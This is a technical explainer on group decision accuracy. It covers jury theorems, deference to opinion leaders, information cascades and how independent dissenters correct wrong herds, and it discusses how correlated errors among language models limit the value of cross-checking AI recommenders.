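In the last row, weighing corrects fewer errors than counting because it lets the recommendation influence a result that eleven independents would otherwise decide alone. But it preserves 98% of the recommender's correct answers, compared with 92% for counting.

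Weighting votes also helps when members differ in ability. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider two voters with 90% accuracy and three with 60%. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better voters alone. A properly weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. Under that weighting, the two better voters decide the outcome when they agree, and the other three decide it when they don't.

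All this requires knowing how many members were independents, which a ballot doesn't show. A vote of eight to three in favour of the recommendation, for example, can support either decision. If exactly three members were independents, all of them dissented, and the group should overrule the recommender. If all eleven were independents, eight of them confirmed the recommendation, and the odds in its favour are about 390 to 1.

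When all the independents are equally accurate, the group doesn't need to know who they are. Only independents ever dissent, so the group can work out how many of them voted each way from the tally and the number of independents. But it needs the correct number of independents and a correct estimate of their accuracy. If one of the three supposed independents has copied the recommender, the three will never all dissent, and the group's accuracy returns to 85%. If the group assumes its independents are 70% accurate when they are only 60% accurate, the three-dissenter rule lowers the group's accuracy to about 83%, which is worse than always following the recommender.

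### Can votes stay independent when voters defer?

So far, we have assumed that followers copy the recommender regardless of the question. The review by Grofman and colleagues includes a theorem by Owen about voters who follow an opinion leader, which he subtitled "Think for Yourself, John". Estlund (1994), in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, considers that advice unwarranted. He argues that voters can become more accurate by deferring to a leader and still satisfy the jury theorem's condition.

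Estlund's argument depends on the theorem's independence requirement, which is that one voter's being right is no evidence that another is right. Voters don't have to form their views in isolation. He shows with an example that they can defer to a leader and still meet the requirement. The leader is right 80% of the time, and each of two voters agrees with the leader on 60% of questions. The probabilities are as follows.

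| | Both voters right | Exactly one right | Neither right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

Each voter is right 60% of the time, and both are right 36% of the time. Since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, their votes are independent. Estlund compares them with voters who ignore the leader and are right only 55% of the time. Deference raises accuracy by five percentage points while still meeting the jury theorem's independence condition.

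This works only if the voters choose well when to defer. Estlund imagines a reader who votes with the editorials of the *New York Times* seven times out of ten. If the newspaper is right 70% of the time and the reader picks those seven occasions at random, the reader is right 58% of the time. Such blind deference violates independence. To preserve independence, the reader must do what Estlund calls adding wisdom and be right at least 70% of the time, for instance by recognising the newspaper's blind spots or the commercial pressures on it.

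In his table, each voter is right 62.5% of the time when the leader is right. When the leader is wrong, each is right only 50% of the time, and the two voters are always right or wrong together. Voters who ignored the leader would have been right 55% of the time in either case. Deference therefore makes the voters more accurate on average but less accurate when the leader is wrong, which is when the group most needs them. These two voters correct half of the leader's mistakes, whereas a large number of independent voters with 55% accuracy would correct nearly all of them.

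Estlund noticed that such a pattern looks contrived and gave a second example, in which he says the voters are independent overall and also within each row. But in his figures, both voters are right in 23.75% of the cases where the leader errs, and independence would require 25%. To see why this gap exists, let *c*₁ be a voter's accuracy when the leader is right and *c*₀ the accuracy when the leader is wrong. Sharing a leader adds *a*(1 − *a*)(*c*₁ − *c*₀)² to the chance that two voters are both right. The votes can be independent overall only if voters cancel this term by disagreeing with each other more than chance would predict once the leader's verdict is fixed.

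Such a tendency is possible between two voters but not across a large group. Among *n* similar voters, the correlation between any two can't fall below −1/(*n* − 1), because a third voter can't disagree with two people who already disagree with each other. A calculation made for this report shows that the pattern in Estlund's first example is impossible for more than four similar voters, and the one in his second for more than 21. In a large group, overall independence requires *c*₁ and *c*₀ to be equal, which means that the voters are right as often when the leader is wrong as when the leader is right. Estlund proved that deference and independence are compatible, but he left open whether real voters could achieve both. Large groups of similar voters seem able to do so only if the leader's errors don't affect them.

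Part of the disagreement comes from the word "independence". Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four versions of it and argue that the right one depends on how people interact and what evidence they share. *Jury Theorems* describes the dilemma that results. Votes are plausibly independent if the analysis holds the common causes fixed, but under some of those causes most voters will be wrong. Averaging over the causes makes voters look competent, but then their votes are correlated. Holding the causes fixed is more useful for a group with a recommender because it treats the recommender's correct and incorrect answers separately, which is how the 29% limit arose.

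Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, take this approach and conclude that a more reliable leader can make a group less reliable, which sounds like the opposite of Estlund's conclusion. In their first model, voters know how accurate the leader is and apply the deference threshold, so a leader more accurate than they are gets every vote and the group is only as accurate as the leader. Eleven reviewers who are each 70% accurate would be right as a group 92% of the time if the recommender were too weak to follow, so deferring completely helps them only if the recommender is more than 92% accurate.

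In their second model, voters follow the leader on only some questions. Voters are 55% accurate on their own. They follow on 20% of questions if the leader is 80% accurate, but on only 5% if the leader is 60% accurate. The limit for such voters is 9%, so a very large group is right 80% of the time with the better leader and almost always right with the worse one. These rates of following are illustrative assumptions, not measurements, and the result depends on one being above the limit and the other below it. A related paper, *Swing voters curse in social networks* (2016), similarly finds that even truthful recommendations from experts to uninformed voters can make the vote less accurate if one expert's audience is too large.

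The two papers don't contradict each other, because Estlund's voters defer selectively, while Cato and Inoue's copy regardless of the question. In Cato and Inoue's model, the better leader clearly does harm only in large groups. According to a calculation made for this reference, 11 voters reach 74% accuracy with the better leader and 64% with the worse one. With 101 voters the two are about level, at 82% and 83%, and with 399 voters accuracy is 80% with the better leader and 93% with the worse one. A small committee whose members are each right 55% of the time should therefore prefer the better adviser, though a large electorate of such voters might do better with the worse one.

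## How can a few independent choices reverse a wrong herd over time?

When group members choose one after another, an independent 10% can eventually change the minds of the 90% who copy a wrong recommendation, even though they could not outvote them. Later followers see the earlier choices, and those who understand how herds form can tell which of those choices carry information. They give very little weight to other followers' agreement, so the independents' dissents add up over a long enough sequence.

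### What one dissent reveals

In a cascade on "yes", followers say "yes" whatever their private signals are, so anyone who says "no" must be an independent whose signal points to "no". The dissent fully reveals that member's private signal, even if nobody knew beforehand that the member judged alone.

Let *p* be the share of independents. The next member dissents with probability *pq* if "yes" is wrong and *p*(1 − *q*) if "yes" is right. Dividing the first by the second gives *q*/(1 − *q*), the odds of one private signal. The share *p* cancels, so a dissent adds *L(q)* to the log-odds that "yes" is wrong, however rare independents are.

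A "yes" could come from any follower, or from an independent whose signal agrees with the herd. Its probability is 1 − *p*(1 − *q*) if "yes" is right and 1 − *pq* if "yes" is wrong, where *p* is the share of independents and *q* is the accuracy of private signals. If one person in ten is independent and private signals are 70% accurate, these probabilities are 0.97 and 0.93. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.042, compared with 0.847 for a dissent, so it takes about twenty agreements to balance one dissent.

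Bikhchandani and colleagues call a cascade fragile if publicly revealing one more signal, no better than an ordinary member's, could make the next member's choice depend on their own signal again. Cascades in the urn class are always fragile, even after a thousand students have joined, because the followers have added no evidence.

A herd that follows a strong recommendation can be harder to reverse. The 85% recommender from the earlier examples carries slightly more weight than two private signals, so a single dissent will not reverse the herd. Correction then depends on people continuing to choose independently.

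### How many independents a long line needs

Peres and colleagues worked out the best supply of independents for the urn game, which has no recommender. In their model, the person at position *t* is an independent (they say "revealer") with probability *p*ₜ, and otherwise reasons perfectly from the earlier guesses and their own draw. Everyone knows these probabilities, but not who the independents are. The best supply makes the chance of a wrong guess fall as fast as possible as *t* grows.

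Independents must become rarer along the line for the error rate to approach zero, because they also make mistakes. An independent guesses wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the chance of an error at position *t* is at least (1 − *q*)*p*ₜ. If one student in ten always ignored the class, at least one guess in thirty would still be wrong even after every follower guessed correctly.

But independents must not become rare too quickly. If *p*ₜ were 1/*t*², an endless line would contain fewer than two independents on average, and a wrong cascade would continue forever after the last one had spoken. Even a schedule of δ/*t* is too sparse if δ is small. Independents never run out, but the chance that the first two students and every independent up to position *t* all draw the misleading colour falls more slowly than 1/*t*.

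The best schedule is *c*/*t* with a sufficiently large *c*, which Peres and colleagues find by counting dissents. The number of independents up to position *t* grows in proportion to *c* ln *t*. In the urn example, two thirds of the independents dissent from a wrong cascade and one third dissent from a right one. Because dissents are rare and separate, their total roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. As the line grows, the gap between the two expected totals therefore increases faster than their standard deviations, so followers who count dissents become less and less likely to mistake a wrong cascade for a right one.

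For the urn, the chance of such a mistake falls roughly as *t* to the power −0.0287*c*. If *c* is below about 35, this is slower than 1/*t*, and the followers' mistakes dominate. If *c* is larger, the followers' mistakes become negligible, but the independents make more errors of their own than necessary. The best value lies where the two balance. Writing *r* for *q*/(1 − *q*) and *m* for (*r* − 1)/ln *r*, the theorem gives a lowest achievable error rate of κ/*t*, where

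κ = 1 / (1 + *m*(ln *m* − 1)),

and the corresponding *c* is κ/(1 − *q*). In the urn game *r* is 2 and *m* is about 1.44, so the error rate is about 11.6/*t* and the chance of being an independent is about 35/*t*. The first 34 students all judge alone, the hundredth does so with a probability of 35%, and the thousandth with a probability of 3.5%.

The table applies the formula to other levels of private accuracy. The figures were calculated for this reference.

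| Private accuracy *q* | Error rate at position *t* | Chance of being independent | Independents among 1,000 | Independents among 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 39.6/*t* | 98.9/*t* | 327 | 1,010 |
| 66.7% (urn) | 11.6/*t* | 34.9/*t* | 151 | 392 |
| 70% | 7.2/*t* | 23.8/*t* | 112 | 277 |
| 80% | 2.0/*t* | 9.9/*t* | 55 | 123 |

The number of independents needed grows logarithmically, so each time the line in the urn class becomes ten times longer, it needs only about 80 more. Their share falls from 15% in a line of 1,000 to 0.04% in a line of 1,000,000.

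The shorter line already has enough independents to tell a wrong herd from a right one. About 117 of them come after the first 34 students. A single herd lasting from that point to the end would draw about 78 dissents (give or take nine) if it were wrong and about 39 (give or take six) if it were right.

About 50 independents guess wrong in the line of 1,000 and about 130 in the line of 1,000,000, which is a third of the independents in each. Without independents, the class ends in a wrong cascade 20% of the time, so the expected number of wrong guesses is roughly 200 in the shorter line and 200,000 in the longer one. Independents therefore help much more in long lines. The theorem describes the limit of very long lines and does not identify the best schedule for a short one. With eleven reviewers who are each 70% accurate, the theorem's schedule would make all of them independents.

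Even the best schedule lets errors accumulate without limit, although very slowly. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) set a stricter standard, under which the expected number of wrong choices in an endless line must be finite. They study private signals that, unlike urn draws, are occasionally extremely strong, and a planner who controls what people learn about earlier choices and can subsidise one of the options. When learning is too slow to meet the standard without help, no such planner with a finite budget can make it fast enough. The obstacle is a form of countervailing adjustment, in which people's own choices reveal less when they are better informed about earlier ones. A planner who could dictate how people use their signals would avoid this problem, as does a group whose independents ignore the herd whatever they are shown. This doesn't explain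 why anyone would accept that role, since most of the benefit goes to people further down the line.

A group can also have everyone lean somewhat against the answer that currently looks more likely, instead of making a few people completely independent. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) find that a planner would choose this approach and have each person lean harder as that answer becomes more likely.

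### A wrong recommendation and one independent in ten

This extension, calculated for this reference, adds a recommender to the line. The recommender is right 85% of the time, private signals are right 70% of the time, and one in ten members throughout the line is an independent. Followers know these figures but cannot identify the independents. Suppose the recommender wrongly recommends "yes".

The public total starts at 1.73 in favour of "yes", and followers ignore their private signals until it drops below 0.85. Every "no" lowers it by 0.847 and every "yes" raises it by 0.042. Since 7% of members dissent, the average change per choice is

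0.93 × 0.042 − 0.07 × 0.847 ≈ −0.020.

The total therefore drifts towards the truth, even though 93% of the choices are wrong. It has to fall by 0.887 before followers use their own signals again, which takes about 44 choices at this average rate.

In practice, the total moves unevenly. One dissent is not quite enough to make members use their private signals again, and each later "yes" pushes the total back up. Members return to their private signals if two of the first 21 dissent, or failing that three of the first 42, or four of the first 63, and so on. Half of the time this happens within 32 choices, but a fifth of the time it takes more than 84. The mean is about 61, which exceeds 44 because the last dissent usually lowers the total further than necessary.

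Eleven reviewers are too few for independent dissent to reliably reverse a wrong herd. The chance that at least two of the first ten dissent is about 15%, so the eleventh reviewer usually still copies the recommendation.

Once the public total is back inside the band, the question is open again, and the group behaves as it would with a recommender below the deference threshold. It then settles on the correct answer 62% of the time and returns to the error 38% of the time.

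After a relapse, the independents keep dissenting, and on average they reopen the question after about another 41 choices. Allowing for such relapses, followers first settle on the correct answer after roughly 90 choices. There is still about a 50% chance that independents with misleading signals will reopen the question later.

The same behaviour can mislead the group when the recommender is right. Independents then dissent on 3% of choices, and the total drifts further into the cascade by about 0.015 per choice. But an unlucky cluster of dissents reopens the question in about 30% of cases, and the group then settles on the wrong answer 11% of the time.

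When a very long line answers 1,000 questions, the independents eventually reopen all 150 wrong recommendations, and the group corrects 93 of them at the first attempt. They also reopen about 254 of the 850 right ones, and the group gets about 29 of those wrong at first. Further dissent eventually corrects these new errors too. Only the independents' own mistakes remain, at 3% of all choices no matter how long the line becomes.

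A larger share of independents reverses a wrong herd faster but raises the lasting error rate. With 5% independents instead of 10%, the drift estimate rises from 44 choices to 90, while the lasting error rate falls to 1.5%. With 20%, the estimate is 21 choices and the lasting error rate is 6%.

A fixed share of independents is also wasteful in a very long line. Under the schedule of Peres and colleagues, people who are 70% accurate should choose independently less than 10% of the time from about position 240 onwards. The automated recommendation shifts the public total once, by a fixed amount, so by the same counting argument it should delay learning without changing its long-run rate.

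### Why mild overconfidence is not enough

The independents in these models must ignore everybody else completely. That is a demanding requirement, and members who merely overrate their own judgement might be enough. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, studied such people to explain why overconfidence persists although it harms those who have it. Their "entrepreneurs" put too much weight on their own signals. They make more mistakes and die more often, but their choices convey information that the rest of the group would otherwise lose. The best share of entrepreneurs depends on group size, the accuracy of private signals and how overconfident the entrepreneurs are.

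Peres and colleagues compare two versions of this model. If entrepreneurs are modestly overconfident and still give some weight to other people's choices, the chance of a permanent wrong cascade never falls to zero. Learning becomes certain in the long run only if entrepreneurs rely entirely on their own signals.

In log-odds terms, a member who counts their own signal twice will resist a public total of up to 2 × *L(q)*. Once the total passes that point, this member also joins the herd, and their choices stop revealing their own signal. A strong recommender can push the total past that point at the outset. The 85% recommendation is worth 2.05 private signals, so even a reviewer who doubles the weight of their own signal would follow it (a calculation made for this reference).

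Mild overconfidence can still help, because it leads people to break ties in favour of their own signals, but it does not guarantee that the group will ever recover from an error.

Bernardo and Welch relied mainly on simulations, which suggested that the best share of entirely self-reliant members, or independents, shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The later theorem by Peres and colleagues gives the exact rate for a slightly different model, in which members don't know who the independents are. In Bernardo and Welch's model, everyone knows. This speeds up correction, because members can give an independent's agreement with the herd as much weight as a dissent and ignore a follower's agreement. In the recommender example, knowing who the independents are would raise the drift towards the truth from 0.020 to 0.034 per choice and cut the estimate for correction from 44 choices to 26.

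### Putting the independents first

Independent choices help more people if they come early. Sgroi (2000), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, examines forcing some people to decide early, before they can follow others. He considers this strategy from the perspectives of a social planner and a firm with a product to sell, and suggests that firms' promotional activity can be an attempt to overcome herding.

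*Multi-Issue Social Learning* (Bahar, Arieli and colleagues, 2016) describes the basic design. The first members, whom economists call guinea pigs, choose without seeing one another's choices. Everyone after them sees all of those choices and copies the majority. The number of guinea pigs has to grow with the population, but their share of it can shrink towards zero.

Few independent choices are needed when there is no recommender. In a calculation made for this reference, a group of 1,000 people with 70% accuracy does best when about 42 of them are guinea pigs, who choose independently before everyone else. The expected number of errors is then about 16. For 1,000,000 people, the best number of guinea pigs is about 115. The schedule of Peres and colleagues uses 112 and 277 independents for the same two groups. Fewer independents are needed when they choose early, because everyone who follows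 can use all of their signals.

Guinea pigs supply no new evidence after they have all chosen. The majority of 42 guinea pigs is wrong about 0.3% of the time, and when it is, nobody later in the line can correct the mistake. Independents scattered along the line keep supplying new evidence, which also makes them more useful when a recommendation arrives late or the group has already settled on a choice.

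Bahar and colleagues point out that the design also fails if the guinea pigs do not go first. For groups that decide in a random order, they propose a network in which a few "celebrities" see everyone else's choices, while ordinary members see only the celebrities' choices. Most of the earliest deciders will be ordinary members with no celebrity to copy yet, so they judge alone. The first celebrity to decide then sees many independent choices, and later members can safely copy that celebrity.

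The proof's formula requires a group of about 12 million members to guarantee that 90% of choices are right when private signals are 70% accurate. Simulations of smaller groups on more realistic networks also gave good results, although they assumed that people follow the majority of what they see.

All these models fix the order of decisions without regard to how much each person knows. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2023) instead models people who gather evidence until they feel sure enough to decide. Those with the clearest evidence tend to decide first, so the early choices, and the herd that follows them, are usually right. In the paper's other model, people receive one signal each and then repeatedly exchange opinions and confidence levels in synchronised rounds. Because they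 treat every message as fresh evidence, their confidence keeps growing, sometimes in the wrong answer.

Deciding in turn is therefore not always riskier than deciding simultaneously. But neither model includes a shared recommender. When a group has one, members can copy its answer almost instantly, so the fastest to decide may be those who have used their own knowledge least.

### What followers must see and know

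Dissent can correct a herd only if later members learn of it. Often it leaves no trace, as when a reader who doubts a story does not share it. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, studied this problem in cascade experiments that hid decisions not to act from later participants. In the recommender example, hiding every "no" would leave a record of unanimous support. Followers could infer the missing dissents only if they also knew how many people had already decided.

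Followers must also know that independents exist and roughly how many there are. While a cascade lasts, about 93% of members agree with a wrong recommendation and about 97% agree with a right one. Both figures look like overwhelming support, so only followers who know that about a tenth of the group judges alone can tell that 7% dissent suggests the recommendation is wrong and 3% suggests it is right.

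Peres and colleagues assume that everyone knows the true probabilities, and they leave open what happens if people are mistaken about them. The extension gives some idea of how mistaken people can be. If followers believe that 10% of members are independents, the public total drifts towards the truth in both cases only if the true share is between about 6.8% and 15.8% (calculated for this reference).

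If fewer people choose independently than followers expect, followers read too much into the lack of dissent, and they trust a wrong recommendation more as more people choose. If more do, followers see more dissent against a right recommendation than they expect, and they keep losing trust in it. A platform would therefore make errors harder to correct if it claimed that a tenth of its reviewers were independent when only a twentieth were.

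Finally, followers have to give a dissent its proper weight. They will never reconsider if they dismiss every "no" as a slip or as contrarianism. The same happens if they count every choice as one private signal, because 93 agreements then outweigh seven dissents.

Some evidence suggests that real groups contain people who act as the models require. Peres and colleagues cite laboratory experiments by Anderson and Holt in which most participants reasoned well from earlier choices, and many of the others relied on their own information.

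Correction time also depends heavily on how much the independents know. In the experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, news readers did barely better than chance on their own. If a tenth of them had been independents and the rest had followed the model exactly, the drift estimate for reopening a wrong AI prediction would have been about 11,000 choices instead of 44.

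## How accurate and how independent must the dissenters be?

Dissenters can correct a recommender that is much more accurate than they are, provided that they do better than chance and don't all make the same mistakes. The less accurate they are, the more dissents the group needs. Shared mistakes are harder to make up for, because beyond a certain point adding dissenters barely helps.

### How many dissents should overrule a recommendation?

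A signal with 50% accuracy has log-odds of zero, so any number of people guessing at random give the group no information. Signals slightly better than chance each have a small positive weight, and enough of them outweigh any imperfect recommender. Lu and colleagues express the recommender's weight as a number of private signals, *L(a)*/*L(q)*. A group should overrule the recommendation when the independent members who disagree with it outnumber those who agree by more than this number.

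The table applies this rule to a recommender that is 85% accurate. All figures were calculated for this reference and assume independent errors. The fourth column shows how many independents it takes to produce the necessary lead, on average, when the recommender is wrong.

| Private accuracy *q* | Private signals equal to one recommendation | Net dissents needed | Independents needed for that lead | Accuracy of eleven independents who weigh the recommendation |
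|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 28.9 | 29 | 967 | 85.0% |
| 60% | 4.3 | 5 | 25 | 87.0% |
| 70% | 2.05 | 3 | 8 | 95.0% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 2 | 4 | 99.1% |

Reviewers with 60% accuracy can still help. A majority vote among eleven of them is right 75% of the time, ten percentage points less often than the recommender. If they keep the recommendation unless at least eight of the eleven dissent, they are right 87% of the time. The first row shows the accuracy of the news readers in the experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed. A group of eleven such readers should keep the recommendation even if all of them dissent.

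When people do worse than chance on some kind of question, each dissent is evidence that the recommendation is correct. This would apply, for example, to readers who are right about only 40% of a certain type of story.

Katsikopoulos and King (2010), in *Swarm Intelligence in Animal Groups*, simulated groups of 3 to 15 animals choosing between two options. For a single decision, copying the best-informed member was at least as accurate as a majority vote, and clearly better when the average member was at or below chance. But a majority vote gives the expert no more weight than anyone else. If votes are weighted by accuracy, an expert should decide alone only if its log-odds of being correct exceed those of all the others combined. A recommender with 85% accuracy meets this condition against two independent voters with 70% accuracy each, but not against three.

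The same paper also favours pooling for repeated decisions. This result is weaker evidence because the model tracks how often groups use each rule and assumes they switch to pooling whenever the condition for following the expert fails.

### What ten dissenters are worth when they share mistakes

Suppose *n* people make estimates that are equally accurate, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is zero, averaging the estimates divides their variance by *n*. If it isn't, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The group is therefore worth

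*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Statisticians call this the effective sample size.

Ten dissenters with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones (10/5.5). A thousand would still be equivalent to fewer than two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.1, ten dissenters are equivalent to about 5.3 independent ones.

For reviewers with 70% accuracy, 1.8 signals are slightly less than the 2.05 that the 85% recommendation is worth. The formula suggests that ten such reviewers shouldn't overrule it even if they all dissent. But the formula is about averages, and it only approximates the value of a unanimous verdict. Two groups of ten can have the same accuracy and the same pairwise correlation of 0.5 and still deserve different treatment (calculated for this reference):

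- In one group, all ten members rely on the same article half of the time and have ten separate signals otherwise. When they all agree, they have almost certainly read the same article, so their dissent is worth about one signal.
- In the other group, each member separately adopts the view of a common source about 71% of the time. Some members have probably judged for themselves on any given question, so unanimous dissent is worth about 2.6 signals, enough to overrule the recommender.

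It therefore matters how the dissenters came to share their mistakes, and a single correlation figure doesn't reveal that.

The first dissenters also deserve less weight when people share some of their evidence. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) models people who gather both common and private observations until they are sure enough to decide, without seeing one another's decisions. The first person to decide is less accurate than someone deciding alone would be, and early deciders can be up to 20% less accurate than late ones. This is because the others' hesitation suggests that the common evidence is misleading. If their private observations had supported it, many of them would have decided too.

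A majority vote among the early deciders improves accuracy only modestly. This qualifies the finding by Reina and colleagues that the quickest deciders tend to be right. Speed is a much better sign of accuracy when people have separate evidence than when they have all read the same material.

### Errors shared with the recommender

Dissenters may also share mistakes with the recommender itself. If two sources have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both are wrong with probability

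*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this standard identity to study AI models that check the same claims. The identity also applies to a reviewer and a recommender. In the 1,000-question table from the eleven-reviewer example, a reviewer had a correct signal on 105 of the recommender's 150 errors. With an error correlation of 0.3, that number falls to 56 (calculated for this reference). Each dissent is also worth about half as much as evidence, because a larger share of the reviewer's dissents are now mistaken.

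Suppose a reviewer who distrusts the recommender consults a second AI model, which is also 85% accurate. The second model would contradict 85% of the recommender's mistakes if their errors were independent, but only 51% if their errors had a correlation of 0.4. When the two models disagree, their evidence cancels, and the reviewer should rely on their own signal. When they agree, the odds that they are right are about 10.5 to 1 at this correlation, compared with 32 to 1 for independent models and 5.7 to 1 for the recommender alone.

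### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for current language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

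Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of who made them. These percentages can't go directly into the formula for the effective number because they cover only questions that both models got wrong.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation that the formula needs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

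Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Choosing one model from each family didn't help either, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten humans were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task. This suggests that dissenters who use their own judgement are more valuable than those who each consult a different model. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli counts the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct, even when that majority is mistaken.

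Newer models show a similar pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports average error correlations of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions for fifteen models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Correlations were almost as high for pairs of models from different families as for the average pair.

Chen also counted the questions on which every model fails, since no vote among the models can get those right. In a larger pool of 67 models, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. The 5% estimate rests on only 17 problems, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 8%. But Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails together, which is the same problem as with the two groups of ten reviewers.

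### Is a different model or a better model the safer check?

A reviewer might seek a second opinion from another company's model, hoping it will make different errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with fifteen models whose weights are public. They read each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models accepted the same false claim only slightly less often (8.9% of the time, down from 9.8%). With another type of probe, the rate of shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

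The formula for joint errors helps explain this. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared mistakes, and the rest depended on how often each model was wrong. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing a model from a different family is a poor substitute for checking how a particular pair performs. On average, the second model's disagreement exposed only about two fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes.

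Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain why some shared mistakes persist even when developers train separate models. If a model fails because of random choices during training, a developer may get one that answers correctly by training it again on the same data. But if the data lack the necessary information, every model trained on them is likely to fail.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group with unusual but excellent qualifications. A training set of 1,000 applicants includes nobody from this group 37% of the time, and all the models trained on it may then reject such people. A set of 5,000 misses the group only 0.7% of the time (calculated for this reference from the paper's formula). A second model is therefore most useful as a dissenter if it was trained on data that the recommender lacks.

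### When one error reaches everyone

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage an error can do simply because everyone sees it. In the experiment, 600 people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds. Each participant saw a thermometer that was always correct, although the instructions warned that it might not be. From the second round on, they also saw the other members' previous estimates.

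In some groups, the software distorted each estimate separately for every person who saw it. In others, it distorted the estimate once and showed everyone the same wrong number. The distortions were equally large for each viewer, at most five degrees per estimate.

Groups with shared distortions closely agreed on a value at least five degrees off in 21.7% of rounds, compared with 10.0% for groups with separate distortions. Groups that saw undistorted estimates did so in 16.2% of rounds, which wasn't reliably different from the rate with shared distortions.

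In both noisy conditions, people closed about half of the gap between their own estimate and their peers' average in each round, so they didn't trust their peers more when the errors were shared. The difference arose because shared errors cancel out less than separate ones. With shared distortions, the errors that two members saw had a correlation of about 0.64, so the errors seen by all four were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones (calculated for this reference).

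The correct thermometer had little influence on later estimates once people could see their peers' numbers, so people may not use independent evidence even when they have it. The distortions in this experiment affected peers' estimates. A recommender's errors are shared in the same way, but their effect might be larger or smaller.

### People who always oppose or always choose the same option

In a vote, a contrarian who always opposes the recommender cancels out one follower. In a group of eight followers and three independents who are each 70% accurate, turning four of the followers into contrarians lets the independents decide the vote. The group then corrects 78% of the recommender's errors instead of none, but it also rejects 22% of the correct recommendations, and its overall accuracy falls from 85% to 78%.

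When members choose in turn, contrarians also make genuine dissent less informative. In the earlier example of a long line with 10% independents, each dissent was worth one private signal. If another 5% of members always oppose the recommendation, each dissent is worth slightly less than half a signal. The estimated number of choices before followers reconsider a wrong recommendation rises from 44 to about 93 (calculated for this reference, like the figures for the vote).

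This assumes that followers know about the contrarians. Followers who mistake them for independents will take 8% dissent against a correct recommendation as a sign that it is wrong.

Some group members always choose the same option. *Observational Learning with Fake Agents* (Poojary and Berry, 2020) models an online market in which buyers arrive one at a time and see all earlier decisions. Some buyers are fake and always buy, to make a product look good. Ordinary buyers know what share of decisions are fake, but not which ones.

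Only an ordinary buyer can decide not to buy, so that decision carries the full weight of one private signal. A purchase carries less weight as fake buyers become more common. If private signals are 70% accurate, a purchase counts as 0.80 of a signal when 10% of the agents are fake and 0.32 when half are.

As a result, adding fake buyers can make a buying cascade less likely. If just under 31.4% of the agents are fake, a purchase counts for slightly more than half a signal, and two purchases in a row at the outset start a buying cascade. Just above 31.4%, starting one takes three purchases in a row. If the product is bad, the chance of a wrong buying cascade therefore drops from 37% to 21%, as calculated here from the paper's formulas.

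The fake buyers still gain by taking part, since the chance of a wrong buying cascade would be only 15.5% without them. But a very small number of them can reduce that chance to about 13.8%. One purchase and one refusal ordinarily cancel out, but when a few purchases may be fake, the refusal counts slightly more.

These results depend on ordinary buyers knowing what share of agents are fake. If 31.4% of agents were fake and nobody suspected it, a bad product would start a buying cascade about 54% of the time. A group can therefore tolerate members with fixed opinions much better if it knows how common they are.

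### When is it better to follow the recommender?

The formulas for preservation and correction show when a group loses more by rejecting good advice than it gains by correcting bad advice. Compare a long line of people who copy the recommender with a line who treat it as weak evidence and act on their private signals until a cascade begins. Copying is right with probability *a*. The other line is right with probability *aV* + (1 − *a*)*C*, where *V* is preservation and *C* is correction. Setting the two equal and simplifying gives

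*a* / (1 − *a*) = (*q* / (1 − *q*))².

On the log-odds scale, the recommender must therefore carry as much weight as two private signals. If people are 70% accurate, the break-even point is about 84.5%, as mentioned earlier.

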